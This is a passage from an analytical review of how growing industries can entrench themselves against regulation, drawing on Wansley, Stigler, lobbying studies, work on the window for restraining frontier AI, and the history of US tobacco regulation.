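In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), Matthew Wansley, then a lecturer at Harvard Law School, argued that American agencies can run out of time to regulate even when they already have statutory authority. He blamed much of this on the evidence they need before they can make a rule.

A US agency generally has to publish its proposal, invite comments and give a reasoned response to the important ones. It must also show that the benefits of a significant rule justify the costs, and a White House office reviews its analysis. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court, which can strike it down as arbitrary. Each step requires facts that may not exist yet for a new technology. Firms can add to the burden by flooding the agency with comments that it has to answer. As a result, agencies often delay the rule.

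While the regulator waits, the industry organises. It may begin as start-ups with no lobbyists or trade association, and a few years later it may have both, along with good relationships with powerful officials and a larger workforce with a stake in the technology. The regulator Pindyck describes waits only as long as waiting is worthwhile, but the one Wansley describes has to wait until its evidence will survive a lawsuit, which could be long after the best date for adopting the rule.

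Wansley says he can't prove any of this in the abstract. His evidence comes from case studies of fracking and e-cigarettes, with more tentative support from self-driving cars. He chose these three cases to illustrate the theory, so they can show that the sequence is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. Scholars also disagree about whether these procedures slow agencies down. Wansley cites a study of the Interior Department that found little sign of a serious problem, and a rebuttal that criticised its methods.

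Wansley distinguishes two kinds of entrenchment. Interest-group entrenchment is the growth in organisation and lobbying just described. Social-norm entrenchment occurs when the public has accepted a product so widely that a restriction would fail even without lobbying. He asks readers to imagine that mobile phones significantly increased the risk of cancer, though he notes that there was no evidence of this. In 1990, when the United States had about five million subscribers, the government could probably have restricted the phones. Doing so now would be much harder, even if phone companies did not lobby against it.

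Acting early against interest-group entrenchment is fairly easy to defend in a democracy, because it protects the public's ability to get a rule it may later want. Acting early against social-norm entrenchment is harder to defend. If most voters have come to like a product and oppose restricting it, that is at least a plausible reason not to restrict it. A government that acts early to stop them from forming that opinion is trying to control what a future majority will want. Those future voters also have a strong claim to decide, since they will live with the rule.

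Wansley accepts the force of this objection but makes three exceptions. The first is an early accident that turns the public against a technology whose benefits outweigh its risks, so that excessive restrictions become entrenched instead. The second is cultural polarisation. In an experiment he cites, people who had heard almost nothing about nanotechnology showed no division along cultural lines. Among people who read two paragraphs about its risks and benefits, 86 percent of those with a hierarchical and individualist outlook thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23 percent of those with an egalitarian or communitarian one. The third is cognitive dissonance, which can lead people to dismiss evidence that one of their habits was a mistake.

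These exceptions are reasonable but would be hard to apply fairly. Officials can easily blame opposition to their plans on bias or habit, and they would have to make that judgment before the opposition existed.

### Firms that want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that firms usually want regulation, whereas the argument so far assumes that they use their influence to prevent it. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that it operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments can give firms money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Firms often prefer protection from competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then take a share of it. When Stigler wrote, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't allowed a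 single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

If Stigler is right, a growing industry ends up with more regulation, but of the kind it likes. The government loses the option to adopt the rule the public needs, even though it can still adopt others. This can do as much damage as losing the option to regulate altogether. In the two-period example with a harm probability of 0.4, suppose the industry can't stop a later rule but can weaken it enough to halve the net gain. Waiting is then worth 24 instead of 48, the same as if the full rule had only an even chance of passing. That is still slightly better than acting now, which is worth 20.

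Stigler also thought that larger industries probably pay more for favourable laws, because they ask for more and provoke more opposition, but that the cost rises more slowly than their size. The smallest industries are mostly shut out. He tested related ideas by checking whether US states licensed eleven occupations earlier where the occupation had a larger share of the workforce or was more concentrated in big cities. The results gave some support, but more than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he called them "not robust". When he pooled the occupations, urban concentration had a clear effect and size had none. This fits Olson's emphasis on ease of organisation better than the idea that growth brings power.

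Later writers have narrowed Stigler's claim. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article and cites his most famous sentence as the main evidence. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour established firms. For instance, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it far more easily than small ones.

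Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think that the usual aim of lobbying has changed as single-industry regulators have become less common and health, safety and environmental rules have spread. Industry now probably pushes to reduce regulation much more often than to expand it. That supports Callander and Wansley's view of what firms want, but it doesn't show that firms get it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that influence is quite rarely strong enough to make a regulation do more harm than good.

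An industry that benefits from a regulator's decision didn't necessarily influence it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners, and research that Moss and Carpenter summarise found no evidence of improper pressure, though many writers later claimed that existing stations had pushed for the decision to keep competitors out. Similarly, an industry may benefit from the absence of a rule without having caused it.

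### Rivals, customers and divided industries

An industry's growth also gives its competitors a reason to seek regulation. In 1930 trucks carried only about 4 percent of freight between American cities, but the railways already saw them as a threat and turned to state regulation to hold them back. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for those that served only one.

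Stigler compared truck weight limits across states. They were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't compete for, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. States regulated trucking early, partly because the older railway industry wanted them to, and they treated trucking better where it had influential customers. So how long regulation remains possible depends on other organised groups as well as on the new industry. Growth can add to both the supporters and the opponents of regulation, since a bigger industry takes business from more competitors and has more customers to defend it.

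Organised customers can also oppose regulation. In Stigler's state-by-state comparison, veterinarians were the only occupation with a well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later.

Competition within an industry may have a similar effect. Callander hopes that AI firms will also compete in politics. A divided industry would lack the strength to overwhelm the government, and firms lobbying against each other might reveal useful information about the technology. The second benefit is less certain, because his earlier work with Li found that more market competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get firms to reveal what they know about potential harms. Rivals can also unite against a rule that threatens them all. For example, model developers and the companies that build applications on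 their models might disagree about who should be liable for damage, but both would oppose a rule that slowed the release of new models.

### Inertia without lobbying

Rules can also be hard to adopt for reasons unrelated to an industry's growth. Economists have shown that status quo bias can arise simply because changing policy is expensive.

Mittenzwei, Bullock and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Theory of Policy Making*, modelled a government that decides in each period whether to hold negotiations. Negotiating has a fixed cost, plus a cost that rises with the square of the policy change. The government therefore leaves an outdated policy alone until the benefit of changing it outweighs these costs. It may also wait for better information about future prices. They illustrated the model with the European Union's 1992 cut in cereal support prices. Policy in the model changes only occasionally,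 even though interest groups don't become more powerful over time. The size of the effect is uncertain because they knew of no attempt to measure these negotiation costs.

Zhao (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, found a related result for a regulator that sets a pollution standard without knowing how much damage the pollution does. If the regulator expects a change to be hard to reverse, greater uncertainty makes it change the standard by less. If tightening and loosening are equally costly, uncertainty can lead to either a stricter or a looser standard. Lobbying may account for some of the costs of changing the standard, but policy can persist even if those costs don't increase.

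A failed bill is weak evidence of entrenchment. If 5% of bills on a subject pass both when the industry is small and when it is large, the industry's growth has made no difference. To show entrenchment, researchers need evidence that comparable rules become less likely to pass as the industry grows, preferably by comparing it with an industry that didn't grow.

Status quo bias can still be a reason to act early. If majorities for a rule are rare, a government that has one now may not get another for decades. Nishihara's model of occasional opportunities covers this case. But limiting the industry's political power wouldn't make the next majority arrive any sooner, so the choice of remedy depends on what causes the delay.

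### Which kinds of entrenchment a government can undo

Entrenchment is less of a reason to regulate early if a government can reverse it later. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain frontier AI development if they came to think it unacceptably dangerous. The restraints he considers include a ban on training runs above a computing threshold, with AI chips in monitored data centres and international verification. These are much more demanding than most regulation, so a government could lose the option to impose them and still be able to adopt milder rules.

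Barnett lists 15 ways to lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He is most pessimistic about technical changes, such as more efficient training methods or the release of a dangerous model, which he considers almost impossible to undo. Among the political changes, he rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, but societal dependence on AI and public support for it as difficult to reverse. He expects the companies to gain political and economic power and to lobby against restraint. Dependence would grow as AI became part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, and as investors put in money on the assumption of further progress.

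These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the difference between them is plausible. An election or a scandal can end a lobby's access to officials within months, while an economy may need years to replace a technology it relies on. In Barnett's table of interactions, company influence also worsens societal dependence, so an industry that holds power for only a few years could leave behind a dependence that lasts much longer.

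He mentions two things that could preserve the chance to regulate. Job losses or misuse of AI could turn the public against further development. Governments could also restrict the training of new systems while letting people keep using existing ones, which would take less away from those who had come to depend on AI.

Dependence differs somewhat from Wansley's social-norm entrenchment, because someone who has arranged their work around a product is worse off if the government restricts it, whatever they think of regulation. In the two-period example, if dependence doubled the cost of a later rule from 60 to 120, waiting would again be worth 24 instead of 48, even if the rule were certain to pass. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can include that increase as a cost of delay. A government that acts early for this reason only has to claim that the rule will cost future voters less if it comes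 before they rely on the product, not that they will be wrong to want it.

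## Statistical studies of firm size, lobbying and policy

If growth entrenches an industry, bigger firms should be more politically active, and that activity should change which rules governments adopt. Researchers have fairly good evidence that bigger firms lobby more, but much weaker evidence that lobbying determines which rules pass.

### Does size turn into political activity?

*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) found that only about 10 percent of 3,260 listed American companies lobbied the federal government at any point from 1998 to 2006. On average, those companies sold about four times as much as the rest. Among the companies that lobbied, the correlation between sales and lobbying budgets was only 0.28, so size seems to matter more for whether a company lobbies than for how much it spends.

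Large companies differ from small ones in many ways, so this comparison can't show that getting bigger makes a company more political. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) studied mergers instead. They expected lobbying to rise after a merger because rivals compete away part of the profit from a favourable rule, while a merged company keeps more of it. Their data cover American companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1999 to 2017. They added together the merging companies' lobbying spending before the deal as well as after it, so that combining two budgets would not look like an increase.

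They estimated the effect by comparing each group of companies before and after a merger, allowing for revenue, industry trends and the election calendar. They also used economy-wide merger waves, which affect some companies more than others. The average merger raised lobbying spending by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent of what merging companies typically spent. It also raised the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying operation by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, a sizeable change given that only 8 percent of companies lobbied at the start of the period. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and in some versions of the analysis the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

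The increase was larger when the merging companies were big or in the same industry, and trade associations spent more too. Cowgill and colleagues also checked whether companies were just lobbying to get their mergers approved, but found little sign of extra spending in the six months before a merger. If merged companies had become political targets, discussion of political risk on their earnings calls might have increased after the merger, but it did not.

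This is the best evidence here that market structure affects political activity, though it comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The estimates also assume that, after the adjustments, companies don't time their mergers for when lobbying would benefit them most. Mergers concentrate an industry without adding customers or workers to it, so the result supports Olson's argument about small numbers of firms more than the idea that rising revenue brings influence. Total spending also can't show whether companies wanted to block rules or, as Stigler would expect, to obtain rules that kept competitors out.

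Other findings are more mixed. Cowgill and colleagues cite McCarty and Shahshahani, who found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. They also cite Bombardini and Trebbi, who found that firms in concentrated industries tend to lobby individually, while firms in competitive ones rely more on trade associations. An industry with many firms may therefore have more political strength than the firms' own lobbying reports suggest.

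### Why companies keep lobbying

In Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra's data, a company that lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next. In a typical year, companies that had lobbied the year before accounted for 96 percent of lobbying spending. The same companies may simply have the same reasons to lobby every year. But starting is also expensive, because a company has to find lobbyists, teach them its business, learn the legal rules and get to know officials. Once it has done this, it has a reason to keep lobbying even in a year when it has less at stake.

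Kerr and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with statistical models that allow for lasting differences between companies. Having lobbied the previous year raised a company's chance of lobbying by 44 to 65 percentage points, depending on the method. So a large part of the persistence in lobbying seems to come from having already started to lobby.

A change in immigration law provided a further test. H-1B visas let American employers hire skilled foreign workers temporarily. Laws passed in 1998 and 2000 had raised the annual limit to 195,000, but the increase expired in 2004 and the limit fell back to 65,000. Because Congress had set the expiry date years earlier, the cut could not have been a response to lobbying in 2004. In a sample of 171 companies with many patents, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2004.

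Almost all the new activity came from companies that already lobbied on something else. Some of these companies hardly used the visas, while most companies that depended heavily on the visas but had no history of lobbying did not start lobbying. Of the 3,260 companies in the full sample, only Nike took up the issue in 2004–2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years.

This persistence supports Wansley's claim that young industries have a period with little political organisation. A start-up facing its first hostile bill has to build a lobbying operation from nothing, while an established company can redirect the one it has. Of the companies that lobbied in two consecutive years, 60 percent changed the set of issues they lobbied on. The persistence also suggests that an industry's political activity won't fade just because the original threat has passed.

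Kerr and colleagues argue that this keeps the same firms lobbying and so makes policy more stable. They show that the same firms keep lobbying but don't test whether policy changes less as a result, and their visa example shows that persistent lobbyists don't always keep winning. Congress nearly doubled the original limit on visas in the first year that it was reached. Two years later the Senate voted 96 to 1 for a further increase. Even critics of the programme expected the companies to keep winning. But after 2004 the companies lobbied harder and got only 20,000 more visas, and about a decade of deadlock followed. One reason was that congressional leaders had tied the visas to a much broader fight over immigration, which fits Olson's view that an industry has less power over questions that divide the whole country.

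### Why it is hard to tell whether lobbying works

The visa episode also shows why simple comparisons of lobbying and policy can mislead. Lobbying on skilled immigration doubled in the same year that the visa limit fell by two-thirds. The cut caused the increase in lobbying, but someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that companies lost visas because they lobbied.

This problem, reverse causation, affects any study of lobbying against regulation, because firms lobby most when they feel threatened. Suppose that 50 industries each face a 40 percent chance of a new rule if they do nothing. They all lobby, which halves the chance to 20 percent. Another 50 industries face only a 2 percent chance and don't lobby. On average, ten of the lobbying industries end up with a new rule, compared with one of the others. Lobbying has halved the number of new rules in the threatened industries,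 but comparing the two groups makes it appear to increase the chance of regulation tenfold.

Campaign contributions pose a similar problem in the opposite direction. In the late 1990s, political action committees, the funds through which American companies and other groups give to candidates, provided about $200 million per election cycle to congressional candidates, mostly incumbents. *Are PAC Contributions and Lobbying Linked?* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Tripathi, 2000) notes that this pattern suggests donors want influence, but that scholars disagree about whether they get it. Groups often give to politicians who already agree with them, so money and votes would be correlated even if no donation ever changed a vote. Studies of tobacco money in Congress face the same problem.

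To measure the effect of lobbying on policy, researchers need something that changes how much an industry lobbies without otherwise affecting its chance of being regulated. The expiry of the visa increase won't work because it shows how policy affects lobbying. Mergers might come closer, though they can also attract regulators' attention. Cowgill and colleagues study the merged companies' spending but don't follow what happened to the rules those companies cared about.

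The evidence that individual companies benefit is better. Cowgill and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that politically connected firms are more likely to receive government assistance and to avoid enforcement. These findings bear on how well a rule works after it is adopted, but they are weak evidence that an industry can prevent its adoption. Defeating a bill usually requires overcoming the people who want it to pass, whereas an official can quietly drop a case against one company.

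Research on how US agencies write rules is more directly relevant, but its results conflict. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence through public comments. Yackee and colleagues later used more data and found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, influenced final rules more than others did. But Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often cite comments, including ones they reject, to protect a rule in court. This fits Wansley's account of agencies that have to defend every step, but it suggests that agencies can answer an industry's objections without giving in to them.

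Tran and colleagues' study covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length. If companies were burying agencies in technical material, their comments should have contained more, so the finding counts against one form of the flooding that worried Wansley. It can't rule out influence through private meetings or Congress, and the study didn't measure whether the comments changed any rules.

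Moss and Carpenter reject simple correlations between industry interests and regulatory decisions as evidence of capture. They cite Gordon and Hafer's research on responses to American mining accidents, which found that political leadership and public attention to mine safety affected enforcement in ways the industry's influence couldn't explain. A study that measured only the mining companies' lobbying could easily attribute to it changes that a new administration had made.

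### Does the side with more money win?

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the largest study of this question, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for four years around 2000. They avoided choosing issues because they were famous. About 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. They attributed much of the failure to a strong bias in favour of existing policy.

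*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the project, describes more than 300 interviews and data on more than 1,200 organisations. Businesses and professional groups had far more money than citizen groups. But the two kinds of group often worked together, so resources were fairly evenly split between the sides of each issue. Rich organisations were no more likely than poor ones to be on the winning side.

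One of their cases is a 3 percent federal tax on telephone bills, which Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Telephone companies and consumer groups wanted it repealed, and nobody organised to defend it. In May 2000 the House of Representatives voted for repeal with only two members against. The Senate never held a separate vote, and a last-minute attempt to pass the repeal as part of a spending bill failed when the president vetoed that bill for other reasons. The budget surplus that had made repeal affordable then disappeared.

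Banks spent decades trying to stop credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members, from taking on more customers. The banks had more money and contacts in every congressional district, but the credit unions often won, helped by a friendly small-town image and a federal agency devoted to keeping their industry healthy. Wealth evidently helps an industry less when its opponents are organised too.

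These results fit the earlier argument about status quo bias, including the point that existing rules are hard to repeal, much better than they fit a simple theory in which growing industries buy their way out of regulation. The telephone tax survived for more than a century, and near-unanimous support for repeal in the House wasn't enough to remove it.

Money can still affect policy when it is only weakly related to success. If both teams in a tug-of-war recruit until they are evenly matched, team size will predict little about who wins, though either team would lose if it sent half its members home. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, counted 214 sides across the 98 issues, or about two per issue. An average across mostly contested issues is also a poor guide to the technical rules that worried Olson, where an industry often has no organised opponent.

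Lobbying spending also understates the strength of an industry that only has to prevent change. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that defenders of existing policy carried out far fewer lobbying activities than challengers. An industry may need to do almost nothing to stop a bill that the committee chair already opposes.

The same point helps with the long-standing puzzle of why companies spend so little on politics when so much is at stake. Leech and colleagues put federal lobbying by all interest groups at about $2 billion a year, and the median company that lobbied in Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra's data spent only $164,000 a year. One explanation is that political spending buys little, so companies sensibly limit it. Another is that companies leave the lobbying to others in their industry, as Olson would predict. A third possibility is that blocking a rule is cheap, in which case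 small budgets should not reassure a government that wants to regulate later.

The influence of a few groups may also matter more than total spending. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the Baumgartner findings with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups affect whether policies pass. The two findings are compatible if spending by the many groups on each side largely cancels out while a small top tier keeps its influence. If so, growth would matter most when it moved an industry into that tier. Kerr and colleagues likewise found that a small set of top companies lobbied in every year of their sample and accounted for 35 percent of the spending.

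### Has anyone measured the closing rate?

None of these studies estimates the closing rate λ, and there seems to be no published estimate of it. Cowgill and colleagues measure how lobbying changes after a merger, and Kerr and colleagues measure how long lobbying lasts. Neither result shows how much less likely a rule becomes. Converting an extra $140,000 a year in lobbying into a closing rate would require knowing how that money affects a bill's chances, which is the least certain part of the evidence.

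The Baumgartner project comes closest to testing whether the option to regulate is lost, because it followed issues over time. Policy had changed on roughly three in ten issues after two years and four in ten after four, an increase noted in the Progressive Policy Institute's commentary on the book. So only about one in seven of the issues still unchanged after two years changed in the next two. This slowdown doesn't show that issues become harder to change as time passes. It would occur even if they didn't, because the easiest changes happen first and the issues left over were harder from the start.

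The sample also leaves out the cases that matter most for entrenchment, the rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose. The researchers explained at the political science site Good Authority that they chose lobbyists at random from disclosure reports and asked what they were spending the most time on that week, which is a good way to sample active fights. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have since returned to the 98 issues to see whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. The longer period helps, but many of the industries were already old and politically organised when the original study began.

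To estimate a closing rate, researchers would have to follow industries from their beginnings, including ones that stayed small. For each industry, they would need to list possible rules at the start, drawing on foreign laws, agency staff papers and technical research. A list made later from bills in Congress would leave out the rules that lobbying had kept off the agenda. They would record the industry's revenue, workforce and number of firms each year, along with the evidence of harm and what happened to each rule. Comparing American states would help, since the same industry can be large in one state and almost absent in another.

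Estimating the closing rate wouldn't require a huge number of industries. If the true rate were 10 percent a year and researchers followed 30 industries for ten years, the option to regulate would be lost for about 19 of them. Researchers could then estimate the rate at between roughly 6 and 16 percent, assuming that it was constant and that the outcome in one industry didn't affect the others. In Pindyck's pollution example, the advice to wait changes only at 36 percent, so it would hold across this whole range. If only ten of the industries turned out to be harmful, the range for those ten would widen to roughly 5 to 22 percent.

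Researchers would find it much harder to tell when the option to regulate had closed. A statute that forbids an agency to act is clear evidence, but a year without a proposed rule could mean that officials had given up, saw no need for one, or were still waiting for better information. Researchers would need internal documents and interviews to distinguish these explanations, and would have to keep following industries after an apparent closure in case the option reopened.

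## Tobacco

American cigarette regulation is useful evidence because Congress took particular powers away from regulators on known dates, and regulators later regained some of them. It is a poor test of how quickly a young industry gains influence, since cigarettes were a mass product before most of the evidence against them existed. By the early 1960s more than 40 percent of American adults smoked. Farmers in several southern states depended on tobacco, and governments taxed every pack.

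Regulators may never have had an early chance to act on tobacco. In 1914 the predecessor of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had no authority over tobacco sold without medical claims, and in 1929 Congress rejected a bill to grant that authority. Much of the legal history below comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), which depended on that history.

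### Warnings that shut out stronger warnings

On 11 January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking substantially raised the death rate. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a rule seven days later. The final version, issued that June, would have required every pack and advertisement to state that smoking is "dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

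That rule never took effect. Congress asked for a delay and then passed its own law in 1965, which required the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" on packs but no warning in advertisements. The law also barred anyone else, including the states, from requiring a different health statement on the pack. Legislators had rejected four bills since 1963 that would have put smoking products under the FDA.

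The ban on other warnings was due to expire in July 1969. As the date approached, the Federal Communications Commission proposed banning cigarette advertising on radio and television, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed another warning that mentioned death from cancer. Congress adopted the broadcast ban and strengthened the wording on packs. But it also made the ban on other pack warnings permanent, stopped the Federal Trade Commission from acting on its proposal until July 1971, and prevented states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds.

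Congress also left tobacco out of the new safety laws of the 1970s. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals, both exclude it by name. The American Public Health Association and Senator Frank Moss asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to use an older law on hazardous substances against cigarettes with more than 21 milligrams of tar. The commission replied that it had no such authority, but a federal judge ruled in 1975 that it did. Congress reversed that decision in 1976 by removing tobacco from the law before the commission could reconsider.

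States could still restrict where people smoked, and 31 of them introduced or extended such limits during the 1970s. Cities followed, but some states then passed laws that stopped their cities from going further. *Preemption in tobacco control* (1997), a review in the medical journal JAMA, called these laws an emerging public health problem. The option to regulate was therefore lost for some rules and some levels of government, but not for others.

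### How old statutes became a legal barrier

For decades the FDA told Congress that it could not regulate ordinary cigarettes. It changed its position in 1995, arguing that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it. The FDA received more than 700,000 comments on the proposed rule, the most in its history. The FDA's final rule of August 1996 was meant to keep children from starting, because 82 percent of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before age 18. The rule banned sales to minors, free samples and most vending machines, and restricted advertising that young people were likely to see.

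Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. The majority's argument had several steps:

- The drug law requires any product under the FDA's control to be safe for its intended use. The FDA had itself found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if the law covered cigarettes, the agency would have to ban them.
- Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale. A ban would contradict them, so the drug law could not cover cigarettes.
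- Congress had passed those laws while the FDA was saying that it lacked authority. In the majority's view, Congress had thereby ratified the FDA's position.
- Tobacco was a significant part of the American economy. The justices doubted that Congress would have handed over a decision of such "economic and political significance" without saying so clearly.

The first two steps left the FDA with only two options under the drug law, banning tobacco or having no authority over it. A ban was politically infeasible, so the FDA could not impose even modest limits on sales to children.

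The majority said it was relying only on the laws Congress had passed, not on the bills it had rejected. Those laws included the industry-friendly compromises of 1965 and 1969. To the extent that lobbying had shaped them, its effects lasted into the 1990s, when both the FDA and the president wanted to regulate. The four dissenting justices thought the same laws were little evidence of what Congress wanted for the FDA.

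This ruling suggests that an agency can lose authority by holding it in reserve. The FDA had disclaimed authority over tobacco for eighty years, and the Court treated this as evidence that it had none. The industry's size also counted against the agency directly, without any lobbying of the judges. A respectable argument for the ruling is that judges would weaken elected legislatures if they let agencies discover large new powers in old statutes. Congress could still give the FDA the authority with a single law, if it could pass one.

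### Did tobacco money change votes?

*Where there's smoke there's money* (2004) analysed the votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco-related bills between 1997 and 2000. Seventeen tobacco industry political action committees had given those members $6.8 million since 1993, an average of about $13,000 per member. Republicans voted in the industry's favour 73 percent of the time and Democrats 23 percent.

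Members of Congress who received more money from the tobacco industry voted with it more often, even after the researchers controlled for party, home state and tobacco farming in that state. Each additional $10,000 was associated with a 9.8 percent higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote among Democrats and 3.5 percent among Republicans. Even if money caused all of that difference, it mattered much less than party. The average Senate Republican received $22,004, which would raise the likelihood by about 8 percent at that rate, while Republicans sided with the industry more than three times as often as Democrats.

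The study adds up contributions over eight years, so some of the money arrived after the votes it is supposed to explain. The companies may have been rewarding friendly legislators or helping them stay in office.

Monardi and Glantz (1998), in *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?*, found a similar relationship among state legislators. It held after they controlled for party, majority status and leadership positions and, in California, for voters' attitudes and legislators' personal characteristics as well. A separate analysis of Ohio found no statistically significant relationship.

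Wright (2004), in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000*, concluded that the general views of members of Congress on business and regulation explained the tobacco industry's success better than its contributions did. Contributions had only sporadic and limited effects on cigarette taxes and regulation, and a clear influence only on agricultural questions. Members from tobacco-growing areas did not control the outcome either, and in most cases were too few to protect even the growers' price supports.

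These results may conflict partly because party is a crude measure of belief. An analysis that controls only for party would attribute to money some votes that pro-business Democrats would have cast anyway because of their beliefs. It would also find a stronger link between money and votes among Democrats, as *Where there's smoke there's money* did. Wright's explanation therefore seems more convincing for the average vote.

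An effect too small to show up reliably across dozens of votes could still have decided a close one, such as the 1998 vote on Senator John McCain's broad tobacco bill. The bill would have raised cigarette prices and given the FDA authority over tobacco. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Industry Contributed $32 Million Since 1995 to Thwart Public Health Policy* records that 57 senators voted to end debate on 17 June. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so the bill died despite majority support.

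Another attempt failed in 2004, when House and Senate negotiators dropped a provision on FDA authority even though most of the Senate negotiators supported it. Negotiators who opposed it had received an average of $27,255 from tobacco committees since 1999, compared with $5,505 for those in favour, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The advocacy group did not adjust this comparison for party or ideology. Both episodes show how many opportunities the American system gives a minority to block a bill.

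### Smokers, taxes and weak opponents

Tobacco companies benefited from conditions that lobbyists did not create. In 1964 Anthony Celebrezze, the secretary responsible for health, urged Congress not to put cigarettes under the drug law. He feared that this might outlaw them, which he thought Americans would not accept after Prohibition. In 1996 the FDA gave related reasons for not wanting a ban. Addicted smokers would go into withdrawal, the health system might be unable to treat them all, and a black market would probably sell them more dangerous products.

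A ban would therefore have been very difficult even if the companies had spent nothing on politics. This is Wansley's social-norm entrenchment, strengthened by addiction. It also raises his democratic objection in an awkward form, because many of the smokers whose wishes counted against a ban had become addicted as children.

Smokers' votes are a much weaker explanation for what happened to the warnings. Congress blocked stronger labels in 1965 and again in 1969, though they would have taken nothing away from smokers, while dozens of states adopted restrictions on where people may smoke, which do inconvenience them. If opposition from smokers had been the main obstacle, the labels should have been easier to pass. The pattern looks more like organised industry influence over the details of national law, where Olson expected small groups to do best. Congress did have one good reason for preemption,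 since a different label for every state would have been expensive and confusing.

Health groups were also less effective than they might have been. RAND's *The Politics of Antismoking Legislation* (1994) compared six states and found that the way each side framed the debate and a lack of leadership from medical and health organisations were common barriers to strong smoking laws. Those organisations had members and public respect, so the industry's wealth alone doesn't explain their failure to lead.

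Tax revenue gave governments an interest in cigarette sales, but also a reason to raise cigarette taxes, which discourages smoking. Revenue therefore helps explain why no government wanted a ban, but does little to explain the resistance to warnings or to limits on marketing to children.

### How the option reopened

Smokers had been suing cigarette companies since the 1950s and had almost always lost, partly because juries held them responsible for choosing to smoke. This began to change in 1994, when a former paralegal leaked thousands of pages of internal files from Brown & Williamson, including a 1963 memo in which the company's lawyer had called nicotine addictive. Mississippi sued the industry the same year to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, worked badly against a state seeking to recover its own costs.

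Other states filed similar suits. Florida passed a law that made its claim easier to win, and the industry and its allies sued to block it, as the Surgeon General's report *Reducing Tobacco Use* describes. In 1997 the companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a national deal that required an act of Congress, but the resulting McCain bill failed in the Senate.

The states then settled without Congress. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, having already settled with the other four. They also accepted limits on billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, some of them similar to those in the FDA's blocked rule. But payments fall when cigarette sales do, so the settlements also gave every state a financial interest in continued smoking.

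Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported the law, and its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Their complaint was plausible, because limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from Philip Morris's Marlboro. The law also let products already on the market by 15 February 2007 stay there but required an FDA order for anything newer, as Wansley explains.

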